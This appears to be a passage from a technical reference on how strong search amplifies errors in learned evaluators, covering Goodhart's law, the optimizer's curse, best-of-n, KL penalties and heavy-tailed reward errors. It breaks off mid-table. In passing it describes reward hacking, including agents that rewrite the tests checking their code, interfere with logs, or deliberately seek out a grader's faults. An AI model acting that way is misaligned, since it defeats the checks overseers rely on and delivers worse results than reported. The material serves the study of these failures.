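# How strong optimisation amplifies errors in a learned evaluator of plans

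## Plans, evaluators and search

Many artificial intelligence systems decide by search. They generate possible plans, score each one, and keep the one that scores highest. The scores come from an evaluator, which may be a learned model, a set of tests, a formula or a person. Designers rely on an evaluator because they can rarely express their real goal in a form a machine can compute, so the scores only approximate that goal. A search for high scores finds good plans, but it also finds plans that the evaluator overrates, and a harder search finds more of the overrated ones. When the score keeps rising while the results get worse, researchers call this overoptimisation.

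Whether a given evaluator can bear a given search depends on a handful of quantities, and most of them are open to estimate.

### Plans and their scores

A plan is a sequence of actions that a system could carry out. The planning horizon, H, is the number of steps ahead over which the system makes and scores plans. With b options at each step there are b^H plans, since each extra step multiplies the number by b. The running example is an agent with ten options per step, which has 1,000 plans when it looks three steps ahead and ten billion when it looks ten steps ahead. A language model writing an answer fits the same description. Each step adds one token (a word or piece of a word), b is the vocabulary size, and the plan is the finished text.

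Every plan p has a true value V(p), which is how good its results are by the designers' intended standard. The evaluator gives the plan a score U(p). Misspecification is any difference between the two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the scores fail to preserve the order of preference among outputs. The narrower usage suits a search that only takes the top-scoring plan, because doubling every score doesn't change which plan it picks. But an assessor also wants to use U to forecast V, so the size of the error matters as well as the order.

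Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, so b = 2, H = 2 and there are four plans.

| Plan | True value V | Score U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

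The evaluator is exactly right about three plans out of four. A system that takes the highest score crashes the trains.

Wang and colleagues identify a typical weakness in each of several kinds of evaluator. A model trained on human judgements reduces many different considerations to a single number. An AI judge inherits the blind spots of the model it is built on. A program that checks answers, such as a set of unit tests for code, gives an objective verdict but checks only the final result, not how the system reached it.

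### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model is an evaluator learned from judgements, usually comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer stated preferences between pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour. Much chatbot training now uses the same idea.

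*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure for training a reward model. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers. They then sample two replies from it for each of many prompts, and a person marks the better reply in each pair. The reward model learns from these marked pairs. It is typically a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

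What connects the numbers to the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(U(y₁) − U(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will prefer each one 50% of the time. With a lead of 1, it predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and with a lead of 3, 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(U(chosen) − U(rejected)). This loss is about 0.13 for a pair in the right order with a lead of 2 and about 2.13 for the same pair in the wrong order, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model still gets wrong.

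The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 8 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes training the reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

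Accuracy on held-back pairs is also a limited measure, because those pairs, like the training pairs, came from the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues show that this matters even with unlimited labels. A reward model generally cannot reproduce human judgement exactly, so training settles on the best compromise for the replies in the data. Further training changes the replies the language model writes, and a different compromise would be best for the new ones. More labels on the old replies do not close that gap. Ackermann and colleagues partly closed it without new labels by giving more weight to the old pairs that the changed model would be more likely to write, then retraining the reward model on them. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks.

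Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, assume the same limit. They suppose that a reward model agrees with the true ranking on most pairs of outputs drawn from the model that supplied the training data, but they make no assumption about its agreement on other outputs.

Suppose that the reward model greatly overrates one output in a million. At most two in a million random pairs will contain such an output, so a test on held-out pairs will almost certainly miss the fault. A search through ten million outputs will find about ten of them, and each will score higher than nearly every other output.

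### Search and its strength

The simplest search is best-of-n. The system draws n candidates y₁, …, yₙ from a base distribution, meaning the distribution of its outputs before any selection by score, and keeps the one with the highest score:

y = the yₖ with the largest U(yₖ), for k from 1 to n.

Best-of-n does not change the underlying model. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the expensive tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a single query.

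Argmax is the limiting case, in which the search compares every possible plan:

p* = the p with the largest U(p), out of all b^H plans.

No real system searches all possible long-horizon plans for the highest-scoring one, but doing so is a standard idealisation of a powerful planner. Best-of-n approaches this ideal as n grows, provided that the base distribution gives every plan some chance. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model step by step so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

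Optimisation strength is how far the search moves choices from what the system would have done without it. One measure is the number of plans compared. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution P has moved from a starting distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = the average, over x drawn from P, of log(P(x) / Q(x)).

The divergence is the average natural logarithm of the factor by which the search has raised the probability of each output the system now produces. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. If every output the system now produces has become ten times as probable, it is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the base distribution for the agent with ten options per step picks plans uniformly at random, argmax raises the probability of one plan from 10^(−H) to 1, a divergence of about 2.3 × H nats.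 Each step added to the horizon therefore adds about 2.3 nats to the strength of a full search.

Many papers have calculated the divergence for best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although the literature had assumed it was exact. If a system has only two possible outputs, and they are equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7, however many samples the system draws. The bound is close to exact when each output is so improbable that the n samples seldom include repeats, as is normal for long texts and moderate n.

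KL divergence is useful for measuring how strongly a model has been optimised within one search method, but not for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce a similar effect. A model can drift in ways that increase divergence without affecting the score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A safe divergence limit measured for best-of-n therefore does not carry over to a system trained by reinforcement learning.

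The railway junction example shows how the strength of a search affects an error in the evaluator. Cross and colleagues describe searches with an adjustable power k, in which each plan's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(kU), where U is the plan's score. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and as k grows they concentrate on the highest-scoring plan. With the four plans equally likely at the start, the averages are as follows.

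| Power k | Chance of a crash | Average score U | Average true value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The evaluator is the same in every row, but the effect of its one mistake grows with optimisation power, from almost none to deciding the outcome. Anyone watching only the score would see steady improvement.

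### Goodhart's law

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the most quoted version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

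The adage gives no rate at which a measure becomes unreliable, and it combines several mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, lists four. In the regressional kind, the measure is an imperfect correlate of the goal. For example, a basketball team that picks players by height alone will get tall players who are, on average, less good than their height suggested. The extremal kind occurs when optimisation pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds, as happens with a reward model when outputs stop resembling its training data. The causal kind occurs when an agent acts on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. The adversarial kind occurs when another agent exploits the measure for its own ends.

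How much harm follows depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the simplest case, in which the score is the true value plus an error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. When very large errors are more common than very large true values, as with some power-law distributions, score and true value can be negatively correlated among the top scorers, which makes choosing among them by score worse than useless. Knowing only that an evaluator is misspecified, as nearly all are, therefore gives little indication of how much harm will follow.

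### Where the evaluator acts

An evaluator can provide reward during training or select among candidates during use, or its output can be the agent's goal. The same error has different effects in each role.

During training, an error in the evaluator affects the model only if the model produces outputs that score higher because of the error often enough for training to reinforce them. The trained model then tends to keep producing such outputs, even after the developers remove the evaluator.

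When an evaluator is used to select among a model's answers, its error can affect only the choice among the candidates drawn. If the system draws 16 answers and none of them triggers the error, the error does no harm on that occasion. If one does, it will probably be selected. Selection doesn't change the model, so switching it off removes the effect from all later answers.

An agent whose main aim is a high output from the evaluator, called a grader in this role, has a reason to study how the grader works and construct a plan that exploits a fault, including faults that random sampling would almost never find. An agent can also use an evaluator without having this as its main aim. For example, someone who picks a restaurant by its ratings wants a good dinner, and would be annoyed to learn that the ratings were fake. Training an agent with a grader does not determine whether the agent will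 aim at the grader's output.

In all of these cases the evaluator works as built, taking in a plan and returning a number. Wang and colleagues put tampering with a physical grader in a class of its own, with examples such as an agent that rewrites the tests meant to check its code or interferes with the logs. Tampering calls for access controls, because a more accurate U does not stop an agent from overwriting the number. An evaluator protected from all interference can still give a bad plan a high score, and this reference is about such errors.

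Someone who has to judge whether an evaluator can bear a search then faces these questions, in this order:

1. By how much does picking the highest score inflate that score, the effect that statisticians call the optimizer's curse?
2. How many plans does the search range over, and how accurate must the evaluator be for that number?
3. How many steps ahead should the system plan?
4. When a real system optimises against this evaluator, at what strength does true value begin to fall, and how far does it fall?
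5. Should the agent aim at the evaluation or at the thing evaluated?
6. If the agent is to act on values of its own, how accurate must those values be?
7. Does the agent that came out of training in fact aim at its grader?
8. How strong may the search be, and what will keep it within that limit?

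## Estimate how much selection inflates the score

An evaluator can be right on average about every plan and still overrate the plan that a search picks, because taking the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They discussed business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate, but the argument holds for any choice by score.

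### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose that the evaluator is unbiased, so that for every plan the error U(p) − V(p) averages zero. Let p* be the plan with the highest score and q the plan with the highest true value. V(p*) is at most V(q), because q is truly the best, and U(p*) is at least U(q), because p* scored highest. Subtracting gives

V(p*) − U(p*) ≤ V(q) − U(q).

The right-hand side averages zero because q is the same plan whatever errors the evaluator makes. The left-hand side is the surprise on learning the chosen plan's true value, so that surprise is zero or negative on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the average is zero only when the search is certain to choose correctly.

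The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's example of three options that are all worth zero, with normally distributed estimation errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the average disappointment because the true value is zero. With thirty options the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, because errors then change the winner less often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced faulty simulation figures for that case, but the pattern held.

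### The normal case

Plans usually differ in true value, so a wider search tends to find better plans as well as inflating the score. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.5. The scores then have a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.118.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.118, so the winner of a best-of-1,000 search scores about 3.24 × 1.118 = 3.62. True value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the scores. For normal distributions, it also accounts for 80% of any particular score on average, so the winner's true value averages about 2.90.

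| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Disappointment | True value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 4.86 |

Disappointment triples from the top row to the bottom, but so does true value, so more search still helps. At every search size, selecting with the imperfect evaluator yields 89% of the true value that a perfect one would.

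Write s for the standard deviation of true value, e for that of the error, and z for the average highest of n standard normal draws, which grows roughly as √(2 ln n). Then:

- winner's score = z √(s² + e²)
- winner's true value = z s² / √(s² + e²)
- disappointment = z e² / √(s² + e²)

A worse evaluator produces higher winning scores. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 0.5, the winning plan out of 1,000 scores 7.25 but has a true value of only 1.45. Comparing winning scores is therefore a bad way to choose between evaluators.

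An assessor can estimate the 80% figure directly. People judge a random sample of plans as carefully as they can, and the assessor fits a straight line that predicts their judgements from the scores. When a plan scores above the average, the slope is the share of that lead that is real. Random noise in the judgements makes the slope less precise but does not bias it. The line also converts a reward model's scores, which have an arbitrary scale, into the units of the judgements.

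### The Bayesian correction and its limits

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to stop reading a score as an estimate of value and to treat it as evidence about value. The assessor starts from a prior, meaning a distribution of how good plans usually are, and combines it with the score by Bayes' rule. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the corrected estimate is

m + (U − m) × s² / (s² + e²).

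In the example this is 0.8 × U, so a winning score of 5.44 becomes 4.35 and the average disappointment disappears. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping one a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which learns the prior from the whole set of options.

When every plan has the same prior and the same size of error, the correction lowers all the estimates without changing their order, so the search still picks the same plan. The order changes when errors differ in size. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labelled 50, and that label is exact. The other nine labels can be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. The commenter had generated those nine labels at random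 for boxes that each held 45 coins, so choosing the box labelled 60 yields five fewer coins than choosing the box labelled 50.

The correction depends on the prior and the assumed distribution of errors, and a wide search will find plans for which they are wrong. Suppose the normal example holds except that the evaluator overrates one plan in 10,000 by a further 10 points. A search through 100,000 plans will include about ten of these, and one of them will get the highest score, about 11.7. The correction reduces this to 9.3, but the plan is truly worth about 1.3, half the average value of the plan chosen by a search through only 1,000. An assessor whose prior allowed for such faults would distrust any score much above 6, but could build that prior only by already knowing about the faults.

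Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, makes this objection in general terms and withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning removes predictable disappointment. The claim holds if the prior is objectively correct, or at least if one of its hypotheses is true. A designer much smaller than the world being modelled can't count on either. Demski puts more trust in calibration, where past estimates are checked against results and corrected until no systematic error remains. But calibration requires cases to learn from, and extreme scores are rare. The *AISC team report*, from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, adds that the best-scoring actions usually lie outside the region where designers have data on true value. The corrected estimate therefore depends most on the prior for actions where nobody has tested that prior.

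Demski also considers a system that is unsure what its designers value and maximises the average over several candidate value functions. If the correct function has less than half the weight, the system may sacrifice it completely for gains on the others. One reply was that this need not happen if the candidates assign large losses whenever something important disappears. Demski agreed that such assumptions help but doubted that they solve the whole problem. The correction is still worth making because it takes little effort and removes the part of the inflation that ordinary errors cause.

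### Tails decide whether more search helps

In the normal example, true value rises without limit. Whether it does so in other cases depends on the errors' tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Under a normal distribution, an error above eight standard deviations is about fifty billion times rarer than one above four. Under a power law in which the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, an error above 2x is only eight times rarer than one above x, for any x.

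A very high score has two possible explanations, an excellent plan or an enormous error, and the more likely one is usually correct. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse several cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In the easiest case to follow, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random plan is worth 0.5 on average.

With exponentially distributed errors, true value rises and then levels off. The exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that if an error exceeds some threshold, the expected excess is the same whatever the threshold. Beyond a certain score, a higher score therefore tells you nothing more about the plan. True value levels off at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at about 0.58 if it is 1.

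When errors follow a power law, the true value of the selected plans first rises and then falls back to 0.5 as selection gets stronger. With such errors, the larger the error needed to reach a given score, the further past that score a plan lands on average. Bad plans need larger errors than good plans to reach the same high score, so those that reach it tend to exceed it by more. The highest scores therefore tend to go to bad plans, and in some cases the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers is as low as −0.5.

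El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from this case that, as a rough rule, selecting a smaller fraction of plans than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about the top half of plans, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for many evaluators. If true value also has a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, and the error is 1/256 the size of the spread in true value, their calculation shows harm only when selecting about one plan in four million. If true value has the thicker tail, the score remains an excellent guide even among the highest-scoring plans.

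In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved matching results for best-of-n when true value has an upper limit and the errors are independent of true value.

| Distribution of the errors | True value of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible value |
| Laplace (exponential on both sides) | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, such as a power law or log-normal | Returns in the end to that of a random plan |

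Numerical calculations with log-normal errors suggested that true value rises, falls and then climbs to a new high, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang doubted that the numbers were reliable and left the question open. Gui and colleagues' theorem implies that any such climb is temporary.

When errors are heavy-tailed, a sound Bayesian estimate of a plan's value rises with its score up to a point and then falls, because an extreme score is more likely to be a mistake. A system that ranked plans by this estimate would pass over those with the most extreme scores rather than just lower their estimates. This would work only if someone had correctly described the tail of the error distribution beforehand.

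### Heavy tails defeat a KL penalty

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise KL divergence from the starting model, to keep outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty may fail to protect true value when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

A heavy tail here means that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx), however small t is. The proof constructs a policy (a rule by which the model chooses its outputs) that behaves almost exactly like the starting model, except that it produces outputs scoring above some high threshold T slightly more often, with total probability c/T. Since these outputs score at least T, they contribute at least c to the average score. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model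 is about (c/T) × log(1/P), where P is the chance that the starting model's score exceeds T. Under a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than T, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as T rises.

For a gain of at least 10 in average score, so that c = 10, the costs are as follows.

| Threshold T | How often the policy exceeds it | KL cost if P = 1/T³ | KL cost if P = e^(−T) |
|---|---|---|---|
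| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

Increasing c can make the gain in score arbitrarily large while the policy's divergence from the starting model stays negligible. If true value has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting model can't noticeably improve it. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

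They also proved that if errors and true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without limit. This is the same as the normal example, but with a KL penalty instead of a fixed number of samples.

The negative result shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training raises both score and divergence, so true value could still rise. They are more worried about training with a fixed cap on divergence. Once divergence reaches the cap, the easiest way to raise the score is often to make rare hacks more severe, which lowers quality everywhere else. A bounded or light-tailed reward removes this danger, but bounding can introduce another error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no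 incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

Best-of-n is less exposed, because drawing n samples can raise an output's probability at most n-fold. If an output has a one-in-a-billion chance of being sampled, best-of-1,000 will select it with a probability of at most one in a million, whereas the policy in the proof may make it a million times more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that the score under best-of-n grows only as a power of log n for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This limits how much selection can inflate the score, but it doesn't ensure that the selected plans are good.

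### Errors that depend on true value

The reassuring theorems assume that an evaluator's errors are independent of how good a plan is. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption, and they give a counterexample showing that unbiased, light-tailed errors are not enough without it.

True values again follow a standard normal distribution. The evaluator scores every plan exactly, except those worth between −1 and 1, to which it adds a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Its scores are therefore right on average at every true value. Only about one plan in a billion is worth 6 or more, but a plan worth 0 will score at least 6 more than once in a thousand tries, because that takes an error of only three standard deviations. So nearly all plans that score 6 or more are mediocre, and their average true value is about 0.4.

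With these exact numbers, true value approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, as search increases without limit, because plans near 1 need slightly smaller errors than plans near 0 to reach the same score. Kwa and colleagues state that true value returns to zero in the limit, which happens if the error's spread is greatest at zero and narrows on both sides. In both versions, unlimited search ends with a plan no better than one standard deviation above average, whereas with independent errors of the same size, true value would keep rising without limit.

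Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal and true value is bounded, the winner's true value approaches the level at which the error's spread is widest as n grows. If the evaluator's errors vary most on bad plans, a strong enough search does worse than picking at random. In one set of simulations this happened within 512 samples, and an evaluator that failed in this way could still rank 83% of pairs correctly. An assessor should therefore check which plans the evaluator's errors vary most on, as well as how large its errors are overall.

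When errors are heavy-tailed, the harm from stronger search can be unbounded. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but worse plans have heavier error tails. As the search strengthens, the winner's true value falls towards minus infinity. Evaluators are usually judged by their average error and error variance, which would be the same here for good plans and terrible ones.

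Dependence between true value and error is not always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied true values and errors that are jointly normal and may be correlated. As long as true value varies more than the error does, it keeps rising with the score. They call this case benign because the average true value of the top candidates still improves, even though the score becomes less useful for distinguishing among them. Larger errors with a strong negative correlation to true value can make true value fall as the score rises, but then the two are negatively correlated from the start, which a small sample would reveal. They also give a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low true value. Search there drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the power-law tail is thinner, so the thickness of the tail alone doesn't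 determine how much harm results.

### Which kind of failure is it?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the four kinds of failure in detail, and readers can use its categories to tell which of these results apply to a given evaluator.

Regressional failure is the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it affects every inexact measure. It occurs in the example with normal distributions and also when errors are independent and heavy-tailed, where the results are much worse. An assessor can deal with the mild form by shrinking the estimate.

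Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes of extremal failure. In the first, the evaluator is a simplification that fits ordinary cases but becomes inaccurate at the extremes. In the second, the evaluator is right about ordinary cases, but the relation between score and value is different at the extremes. Measurement may fail there, as when wind exceeds the speed an instrument was designed for. Or the world may work differently there, as when the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. The plans overrated by 10 points are an extremal failure. Shrinkage estimated from ordinary plans does not correct their scores, so an assessor has to examine high-scoring plans in particular.

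Causal failure occurs only when someone acts on the world rather than just selecting from it. A teacher who drills pupils in test technique raises their marks on two different tests and weakens the link between marks and learning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate something similar with a recommender system whose suggestions change its users' tastes. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system underestimated how strongly users form habits. Its correlation with the real goal was 0.8, yet the version it ranked highest scored 986 on that goal, while another version would have scored 56,539. Data from before deployment can reveal this kind of failure only if they include the effects of acting.

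Adversarial failure involves another agent with goals of its own. In the story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Tail estimates offer little protection against this because they describe how often errors turn up by chance, whereas an agent can look for errors deliberately.

### What samples reveal about a tail

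Kwa and colleagues tried to find out which kind of tail the scores of real reward models have. They tested one model built on Pythia 1.4B, a small open language model, and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The researchers compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard formula for measuring how heavy a tail is from the largest values in a sample.

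The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling seldom reaches the far tail, Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The natural logarithm of the chat model's probability of writing it was about −1,340, so producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. On this evidence, catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical danger for these two models.

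Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that were small even in 2024, and they inferred the tail of the errors from the tail of the scores. They consider this inference strong because two heavy tails would rarely cancel to leave a light one. Their search also covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light tails don't fully explain the results of Gao and colleagues, who had already found that true value falls under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that errors depend on true value, which a plot of the scores cannot show.

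Tail estimates can easily mislead. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of language models' replies and estimated the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. A pilot with 2,000 prompts suggested that adding noise to a model's inputs raised the index by 0.28, and the fit passed the standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. By Zhou's formula, if the top 5% of scores count as the tail, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 31,400 prompts, and detecting 0.05 takes about 125,600.

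The scale of the scores caused a separate error. The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, which made the tails look very heavy, with indices from 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the indices were close to zero or slightly negative. The estimate also depends on the cut-off. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), whose method selects more or less cautiously depending on the estimated tail for each prompt, notes that using only the very highest scores reduces bias but makes the estimate noisy, because few data points remain.

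Even an accurate estimate describes only the part of the tail that the sample reached. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top fraction d of scores has almost no effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/d. In simulations with up to 512 samples, true value clearly fell when errors came from a very heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with 2.5 degrees of freedom). It rose steadily when they came from a milder one with 30 degrees of freedom, although theory guarantees an eventual fall there too. Gui and colleagues conclude that testing on a finite pool cannot guarantee the results of a search larger than that pool.

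Forecasting scores beyond the range of a sample is possible if the tail continues in the same pattern. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in an evaluation, plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, and extends it to far larger numbers of queries. The forecasts were often accurate, but the method fails if the evaluation set missed the extreme behaviour altogether. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses extreme value theory to predict the worst query that a deployed model will meet. These forecasts suit behaviour that becomes gradually rarer. They would miss the plans overrated by 10 points, because the ordinary scores contain no sign of them.

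*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true value can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. A rise at small n therefore doesn't show whether true value will keep rising or later fall.

Within the range of a sample, an assessor can learn a good deal by labelling the highest-scoring outputs. Best-of-64 takes nearly half its winners from the top 1% of scores, so labels spread evenly over all outputs mostly describe plans that the search won't choose. Gui and colleagues propose labelling the highest-scoring outputs for each prompt and checking whether they are better than the average output. If they are worse, the search is too strong for the evaluator. The method uses half the data to choose a limit on n, the number of candidates per prompt, and the other half to test that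 limit. On real candidate pools, the highest-scoring outputs were rarely worse than average, and all the cases where they were occurred in code generation.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful. They regard severe failure as a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. Their argument about what can be known is sound for searches beyond anything tested, or for goals whose fulfilment people cannot judge. But an assessor can judge results without a formula for the goal, as people do when they check whether a program works, and can then locate the turning point directly if it lies within the tested range. Their claim that severe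 failure is a plausible default is weaker, since it rests on the number of ways a measure can miss its goal. Failures were rare in Gui and colleagues' pools, which counts against the claim for modest searches, though those pools held only 32 responses per prompt.

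## Count the plans and the accuracy they demand

How accurate an evaluator must be depends on how many plans the search can reach, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Even an evaluator that goes badly wrong on only one plan in a million may therefore not be accurate enough.

### One error in a million

Suppose that, for the agent with ten options per step, one in every million plans is a bad one that the evaluator scores above every good plan. There are a million six-step plans, so one of them is a bad plan with such a score. There are a trillion twelve-step plans, so a million of them are. An exhaustive search chooses a bad plan in either case.

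| Steps | Plans | Plans with a false top score, on average | Error rate that keeps the chance of even one below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 in 100 trillion |

With each extra step, the evaluator has to become ten times as accurate to give the same protection against a full search.

A search that draws plans at random is much less exposed. If ε is the error rate, the chance that n random plans include a faulty one is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of including a faulty plan, and a sample of a million has about a 63% chance. These figures are the same for six-step and twelve-step plans. As long as the error rate stays constant, a longer horizon is dangerous only if the search makes use of the extra plans.

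The error rate may not stay constant as plans get longer. Suppose the evaluator overrates any plan containing one particular run of six actions. One six-step plan in a million contains that run. A twelve-step plan has seven places where the run could start, so about seven in a million contain it. Other faults become rarer as plans get longer, but a single overrated plan can still be enough to mislead a full search.

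The error rate also determines how much testing a search requires. An assessor who checks m random plans and finds no fault can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/m. Keeping the chance of a fault among n candidates below 1% requires an error rate below 0.01/n, and therefore about 300n clean checks. That is 4,800 checks for best-of-16 and 300,000 for best-of-1,000. For an exhaustive search, 300n is more than the number of plans, so the assessor would have to check every plan.

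The n in this calculation should be the number of plans the search effectively compares. This can be far larger than the number it scores, because some searches can prove that a plan has the highest score without scoring most of the others.

### Exact search in machine translation

One example from 2019 comes from machine translation. The evaluator is the probability that a neural translation model gives each possible output, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The translation program looks for a highly probable output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 outputs of 20 tokens, so programs use beam search, which builds the sentence from left to right and keeps only the few most probable partial sentences at each step.

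Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search the whole space of translations. Because adding a token can only lower a sentence's probability, once the program has one complete translation, it can discard every partial sentence that is already less probable, along with all its continuations. They used this exact search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality by BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

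| Search | Missed the most probable output | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
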